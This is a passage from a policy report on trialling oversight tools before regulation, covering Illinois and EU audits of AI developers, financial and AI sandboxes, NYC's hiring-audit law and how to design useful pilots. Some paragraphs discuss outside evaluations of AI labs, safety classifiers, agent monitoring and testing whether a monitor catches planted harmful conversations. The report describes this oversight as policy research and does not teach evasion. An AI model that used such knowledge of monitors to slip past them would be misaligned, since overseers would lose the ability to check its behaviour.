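The EU's powers differ most from voluntary practice because the Commission doesn't need the developer's agreement. If AISI can't verify the final safeguards on a model, it can only say so, whereas the Commission could order access for itself or its appointed experts and fine a company that refused. It could also read evidence that a company had redacted from a public report, which would answer McCandlish's worry about helping rivals. The Commission has held these powers for only a few months, so nobody yet knows how willingly it will use them.

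Voluntary practice arguably gave legislators workable rules to put into law. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions, drawing on years of working without some of these conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum has turned such experience into a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report the conditions it worked under. A legislature that required "independent audits" in 2023 would have had no such standard to refer to and few people able to carry out the audits.

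The opposite reading is that companies are shaping the rules they will face. Critics quoted by CNBC compared the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators get in, what they see and which passages are published. A court or regulator later judging whether an audit was adequate will probably look at normal industry practice, which the industry is establishing now. A developer that has spent two years using the term "embedded assessment" for six weeks of access and a list of approved interviewees will be able to cite that as precedent.

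Both readings fit the dates, since the practice came before the duties. The companies' promises in September also followed the summer's incidents, which would have pushed legislators towards audits whatever the companies had volunteered. The better test is whether the detailed rules include three terms that companies have so far resisted: interviews without the company's approval, access to internal messages, and a neutral person to decide disputes over redactions. If Illinois leaves all three to the contract between developer and auditor, the law will require audits on a schedule, but developers will still be able to refuse these terms.

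Even a well-drafted audit will be of limited use for prediction. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its safety policy, whether its monitors caught planted cases and whether its public statements match its private estimates. Nobody has yet shown that passing such an audit makes a serious incident less likely, and because there are few developers and incidents are rare, it could take many years of audits to find out.

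## What the cases share, and what research on sandboxes adds

Illinois will require audits of AI developers after several years of voluntary evaluation, and the British government made its transparency records compulsory after a pilot. Most other trials of oversight tools have led to no binding rules, though some produced guidance.

| Tool | Who ran the trial | Real users or shadow mode | Participants | What they measured | What followed, and when |
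|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal of software makers (Pre-Cert) | FDA | Shadow mode, beside the normal review | 9 companies | Whether a lighter review gave the same outcome, and staff time | No rule. The FDA closed the pilot after five years |
| Public records of algorithms | UK government | Real tools, with published records | 9 public sector teams | How well the form worked for the people completing it | Compulsory for central departments after two years |
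| Dashboard for X-ray AI | Newton's Tree, supervised by the MHRA | Close to shadow mode, with no effect on care | 2 hospitals, 8 readers | Speed of the data, and agreement between staff and AI | Government accepted recommendations on monitoring 18 months after testing closed |
| Practice assessments for high-risk AI | Spanish government | Apparently neither | 12 systems, of which 11 finished | Readiness for the AI Act, with no results published | 16 guides, eight months after work began. The Act was already law |
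| Outside tests of AI applications | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA | Mostly copies of working systems | 17 applications | Faults, mostly unpublished, and hours of work | Voluntary kit, in draft after a month and final after nine |
| Checks on AI in finance | FCA and firms | Live markets | Two groups of about eight firms or more | Nothing published yet | Evaluation due in early 2027 |
| Text watermark | Google DeepMind | Real users, assigned at random | About 20 million responses | Users' ratings | EU marking duty applied 22 months after publication, but its wording came first |
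| Safety classifiers | Anthropic | Shadow mode | One month of traffic to one model | Refusals and computing cost | No rule |
| Agent monitoring | OpenAI | Real work by staff, then customers | Not published | Mostly coverage | No rule, though OpenAI has proposed industry thresholds |
| Outside evaluation of AI developers | METR and others, on the companies' terms | Real company systems | 4 companies in METR's early 2026 pilot | Quality of the companies' evidence on risk | Illinois audits from 2028, about five years after the first informal trials |

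Only the British records clearly went from a voluntary trial to a binding requirement on the same matter. Legislators in Illinois may have had other reasons to act. Guides came fastest because the organisers could publish them without anyone else's agreement.

The cases count different things as participants. DeepMind's 20 million responses give a precise estimate of how users reacted to a watermark. But for a legislator who wants to know whether companies can comply with a marking duty, the trial is a sample of one company. DeepMind was also the only organiser that assigned users at random, so only its trial can separate the tool's effect on users from other changes at the time.

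### What entering a sandbox did for firms

Researchers have studied financial sandboxes for longer than AI ones, and most of their statistical evidence is about funding. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) covers the 118 firms that the FCA accepted into the first five cohorts of its original sandbox. Because the cohorts started at different times, the paper compares funding for firms that had entered with funding for firms that had not entered yet. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more, or roughly $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half.

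The economists then compared the entrants with firms that never joined, matched by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, and found almost the same result. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, also found that entrants were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

This is careful work, but matching can only control for recorded traits. The FCA chose firms with a genuine innovation and a well-developed testing plan, and such firms might have attracted investors anyway. The economists partly answer this by showing that earlier and later entrants raised money at similar rates before the sandbox.

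The gain is limited evidence about testing, because most of the extra money arrived in the first two quarters after entry, before the final reports on the six-month tests existed. Two effects that don't depend on the test results may explain it. Cornelli and colleagues interpret the pattern as a certificate effect, in which acceptance by the regulator signals quality. They also found that firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from entering, which suggests that the FCA's advice mattered too.

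The study also can't show whether the sandbox increased investment overall. If investors only moved money from firms outside the sandbox to firms inside it, the industry as a whole raised no more. The economists thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, and they did not study oversight tools.

### What regulators say they changed

There is less evidence about how sandboxes affect rules. In 2019, the World Bank and CGAP, an organisation that promotes access to financial services, surveyed regulators in almost 50 countries. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports that half of the 28 regulators that had replied said they had changed rules in connection with sandbox tests "and similar initiatives". The changes covered subjects such as crowdfunding, cloud computing and electronic money.

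Half of 28 is 14 regulators. The true share would be about 30% if none of the regulators that didn't reply had changed a rule, and about 70% if all of them had. The question also combined sandboxes with other schemes, and a regulator that has spent money on a sandbox has a reason to credit it with results. The survey had no comparison with regulators that ran no scheme, many of which must also have changed their crowdfunding rules in those years.

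CGAP checked public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence of formal changes to rules. Both results can be right, since a regulator that starts reading an old rule differently might report a change that no outsider would find in the text of the rules. Formal changes may also take longer than the few years these sandboxes had existed. The survey is best treated as evidence that regulators think sandboxes influence them.

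### Experiments with the rule itself

Zenhäusern (2025), in *Regulatorische Testumgebungen und Evaluation*, a presentation to Swiss evaluators, distinguishes sandboxes from pilot projects. A sandbox clarifies how existing law applies to a firm's idea, while in a pilot project legislators try out a new rule before deciding whether to adopt it. By this distinction, Spain ran a sandbox and the FDA ran a pilot project. The AI Airlock tried to do both.

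Switzerland's trials of legal cannabis sales are a clear example of a pilot project. The law permitting them is meant to provide a scientific basis for later legislation. It limits each trial to 5,000 participants and five years, with a possible two-year extension. Researchers monitor the participants' health. The trials test different types of sellers, including pharmacies, commercial shops, non-profit shops and members' clubs. By July 2025, about 10,400 adults had enrolled in seven trials, according to Transform, a group that campaigns for drug law reform. That is around 5% of the people in Switzerland who use cannabis every month.

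Legislators learn more from comparing several versions of a policy than from finding that one version is workable. But the participants are volunteers, and the cities differ in other ways besides their shops. The first official evaluation covered only how the trials were working in practice, because it was too early to measure effects on health or crime. Even with a well-planned pilot, legislators may wait years for an answer to the question they care about most.

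The Canton of Zurich's AI sandbox is closer to the FCA's scheme. In one project, the town of Frauenfeld spent a year using 24 cameras and image recognition to count free spaces in five car parks. According to the project, drivers spent less time searching and the cameras cost about a tenth as much as sensors in the ground. Zenhäusern notes that there was no systematic evaluation. The Canton of Zurich says that insights from its first five projects "fed directly into regulatory and policy processes", but this is the organiser's own assessment.

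The broadest comparison is *Regulatory experimentation as a tool to generate learning processes and govern innovation* (Bischoff, von der Leyen and colleagues, 2020), in which a German team examined 26 regulatory experiments around the world, from the FCA's sandbox to Finland's basic income trial.

| Feature | Experiments out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Some form of evaluation | 26 |
| Published or estimated costs | 11 |
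| Hypotheses stated in advance | 4 |
| Control group defined in advance | 3 |
| Random assignment | 3 |
| Repeated elsewhere | 1 |

The team sorted the experiments into 11, including the sandboxes, that granted exceptions from existing rules and 15 that tried out new rules. All 11 helped the participating firms to innovate, but only one produced scientific knowledge, compared with ten of the 15. This fits the results from AI sandboxes, whose organisers have often learned more about products than about the tools for checking them.

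The 26 cases are not a representative sample. The researchers chose them for variety and needed enough public documents to study each one, so abandoned or embarrassing experiments are probably missing. They also decided for themselves what counted as learning. The figure of 26 evaluations out of 26 is therefore too favorable, and the true share of experiments with control groups is probably even lower than in the table.

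### Allen's case against sandboxes, and the answers

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, concludes from ten years of financial sandboxes that they help the firms inside them, while their value for regulation remains unproven. She accepts the finding on funding but objects that it leaves open whether regulators became better at their job, or whether anyone except the firms benefited from the innovation.

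She also doubts that regulators can learn much from the firms that apply. Companies that designed their products to comply with the law do not need a sandbox, and companies that claim the law does not cover them will not apply, though both matter a great deal to anyone writing a rule. Regulators also work closely with the firms they choose and want them to succeed, so they may gradually adopt the firms' views (cognitive capture) and may be reluctant to share unflattering results with other regulators.

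She is also concerned about cost. She cites a 2019 report for the United Nations on access to finance, which found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had seriously underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The same report concluded that regulators could settle most questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing, for example through an office that answers firms' queries. In CGAP's survey, these offices, often called innovation hubs, accepted 170 applications on average, while sandboxes accepted 13.

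Cross-border sandboxes have done worse. An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for its first joint tests. Nine passed the assessment and two firms reached live testing. The network has not run a second round. This is a bad sign for AI companies that hope to test one product under several European authorities at once.

Allen is especially worried about generative AI because she thinks its public benefits are too uncertain to justify suspending laws that protect people. She cites an argument by the scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy that loosening rules makes most sense in industries with little innovation, and the AI industry already has plenty.

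The more favourable assessments mostly predate her article, but they address the same points. The World Bank's *Four years and counting*, which summarises research on 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries, concludes that sandboxes can build regulators' knowledge and provide evidence for rules. It reports mixed evidence on whether they increase competition or help firms enter markets. It says "it depends" whether a sandbox is worth the effort, and warns that the number of firms admitted is a poor measure of success.

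A VoxEU column that draws on OECD work lists faster launches, easier financing and better-informed regulators as benefits of sandboxes. It also notes that few rigorous evaluations exist and that schemes offering personal advice to a handful of firms are hard to expand. The World Bank and the OECD thus share much of Allen's reading of the evidence. The main difference is that they treat the gaps as a reason to design sandboxes better, while Allen thinks governments should first ask whether they need one.

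The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, argues that AI sandboxes can respond to new technology much faster than statutes can. His example is the EU's AI Act, which legislators began drafting before ChatGPT existed. Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* cites a firm in the FCA's sandbox that wrote stricter compliance procedures because of its regular contact with the regulator. It also cites the 15% gain in funding as evidence for sandboxes. Allen accepts the figure but does not assume that a gain for firms is a gain for the public.

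Her criticism of relaxed rules applies only weakly to pilots of oversight tools. Newton's Tree added a monitor to hospital software, and the British teams published information they could have kept private. Neither trial removed a legal protection. But her criticisms of who takes part and of regulators growing close to participants still apply fully.

Whether her preference for advice over live testing is right depends on what the regulator wants to know. A conversation can settle whether a rule on financial advice covers a chatbot, but only real cases can show how many of the chatbot's conversations are harmful, how many false alarms a monitor raises, or whether a radiographer still checks the AI at four in the morning. This is the best argument for running a live pilot, and also a reason to leave legal questions out of it.

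### New York's audit law, a rule without a comparable pilot

New York City did not run a comparable trial before regulating software that helps employers choose staff. Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, allows an employer to use such a tool only after an independent bias audit. The employer must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a page by a company that sells information on these audits.

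In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The exact figures need some caution because RiskTemplate is a compliance website and a weaker source than the law firm.

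If they are right, the department missed at least 16 of every 17 possible breaches, and a regulator would reject a chatbot monitor with that miss rate.

The law's design helps explain this. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive checking, so it relied mainly on complaints. Employers who break the notice rule are the hardest to catch this way, because their candidates may not know that software was involved. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

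Employers also risk little by not complying. Fines start at $500, so an employer with a one in 17 chance of being caught faces an expected first fine of about $30. Publishing an audit that shows bias could expose the same employer to a discrimination claim that costs far more.

The comparison with the British records is only weak evidence that the missing pilot caused poor compliance in New York. New York's law binds private employers, whereas the British government was instructing its own departments. Low fines and passive enforcement would have hurt compliance even after a pilot. A trial with volunteers might also have missed the problem, because employers who offer to publish an audit are not the ones who hide their software. And nobody has checked the British records the way the Comptroller checked New York's employers.

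Piloting the enforcement, rather than the audits, could have helped. The department could have sent test applications to a few dozen employers and checked for the notices, which would have shown within weeks that waiting for complaints does not work.

### Four claims about pilots

Supporters say pilots improve the wording of rules, and the cases support this when participants had to use the text. The British teams filled in the form, found it confusing and prompted officials to add a missing field for a tool's performance. Spain and Singapore also revised draft guidance after companies worked with it. Pilots that tested a technology instead improved the rules much less. The FAMOS trial produced no threshold for action that a regulation could have used, and DeepMind's trial had little visible influence on the EU's code.

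Consultation can also improve wording, as it probably did for the code's rule on marking text, and it costs less than a pilot. But people who only read a draft tend to comment on what worries them, and may not notice what they can't answer until they have to fill in a form. A pilot therefore adds most when the rule requires a document, a report or a classification.

Pilots may build regulators' skill, but nobody has tested this. In CGAP's survey, 80% of regulators gave learning about new products as a main reason for opening a sandbox. FDA and MHRA staff did learn from their pilots, but MHRA staff did not examine the companies' data. When Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind ran their own trials, most of the skill stayed with the companies.

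A regulator could measure the gain cheaply by giving its staff ten sample files with known faults before a pilot and ten more after it. New York's department would have been a good candidate, since the Comptroller found its reviews of bias audits inadequate.

Pilots have not predicted compliance well. After the nine British teams completed their records, hardly any other public body published one until the government made it compulsory. Eleven participants finished Spain's pilot, but that does not show they would have passed an inspection.

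However, volunteers' difficulties are more informative than their successes. If well-prepared companies can't meet a duty, less prepared ones almost certainly can't either. Pre-Cert's trouble with data on patients' health and the 520 hours PwC spent on one bank's email tool were evidence of this kind. A pilot can therefore give useful evidence that a rule is too demanding, but only weak evidence that it is not.

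Critics say that pilots delay rules or favour the firms that take part. The evidence for delay is mixed. The British duty came 27 months after the voluntary standard, and the pilot took up some of that time. But the Spanish sandbox played no part in the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk requirements. Politics can also cut a pilot short. Bischoff and colleagues report that Germany planned a three-year test of renewable energy auctions but, under political pressure, put them into general law early. Ontario cancelled its basic income trial after a year when the government changed.

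Favouritism is better documented. The gain in funding is the clearest evidence, and *The Sandbox Paradox* argues more broadly that a sandbox gives some firms advantages over competitors outside it. The AI schemes have tried to limit this. Spain's participants get no presumption that their systems comply, and Singapore's get no official approval. But a company that sells oversight tools can gain in other ways. Advai, for example, responded to the FCA's proposal for live testing and now advises firms in the scheme. It may well be the best company for the work, but a regulator who learns about testing mainly from companies that sell tests is likely to conclude that firms need more tests.

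### Choices that make a pilot useful

Organisers first need to decide what they want to find out. Zenhäusern argues that a trial can serve as an evaluation only to the extent that its organisers know from the start what data they will collect and how they will measure it. The FDA did not settle this at the start of Pre-Cert and ended up with more than 250 measures.

Choosing the question later also produces false discoveries. If a regulator compares two identical groups of companies on ten independent measures, the chance that at least one difference passes the usual 5% test is about 40%. With 250 measures, about 12 differences would pass, and an organiser who reported the most striking one would be reporting noise. DeepMind avoided most of this problem by asking only whether users rate marked text differently and using two ratings to answer the question.

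A threshold set in advance makes clear what decision should follow from a pilot's result. Suppose a regulator plants 200 harmful conversations in a chatbot's traffic and announces beforehand that it will recommend the monitor only if it catches at least 170. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful conversations on average will pass about 99 times in 100, while one that catches 80% will pass about once in 20. So a fairly small test can separate a good monitor from a mediocre one, provided that the planted cases are realistic. Without the threshold, a monitor that caught 163 would probably count as promising. Changi Airport and the hospitals that tried FAMOS had no such threshold.

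Publishing bad results can hurt the organiser, which is why the cases differ so much in what they published. The FDA's account of why Pre-Cert failed is more useful to other regulators than most success stories, and the MHRA published companies' results from the Airlock, including some poor ones. Singapore kept its results confidential, but publishing them without names might have been enough to keep banks and hospitals willing to take part. A table showing, for example, that six of 17 anonymous chatbots gave false answers more than 5% of the time would show legislators whether outside testing finds problems, without embarrassing anyone. Organisers should promise publication before recruiting, because participants are much less likely to agree to it once they have seen their results.

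The organiser also needs the power to act on what it learns, or a firm arrangement with someone who has it. The British government had that power over its own departments, but the FDA needed Congress to act. A regulator without that power should at least ask legislators beforehand what evidence would persuade them, because otherwise even a careful trial may not address their questions.

Finally, a pilot needs an end date and a decision on that date. Lawyers have long used sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law* (Flückiger, 2024) places them in the same tradition as sandboxes. Without an end date, a temporary arrangement can become the rule by default. Canadian securities regulators kept supervising crypto trading platforms with their sandbox tools long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox, according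 to research by the law professor Doug Sarro that Allen cites.

Singapore's energy regulator offers a good model. According to Bischoff and colleagues, its sandbox sets out in advance how the regulator will decide what happens at the end of a trial, including whether a relaxed rule should become permanent for everyone. The regulator can also stop a trial that is not working. An AI regulator testing a monitoring duty could likewise commit in advance to adopt, revise or drop the duty within, say, six months of the last result.
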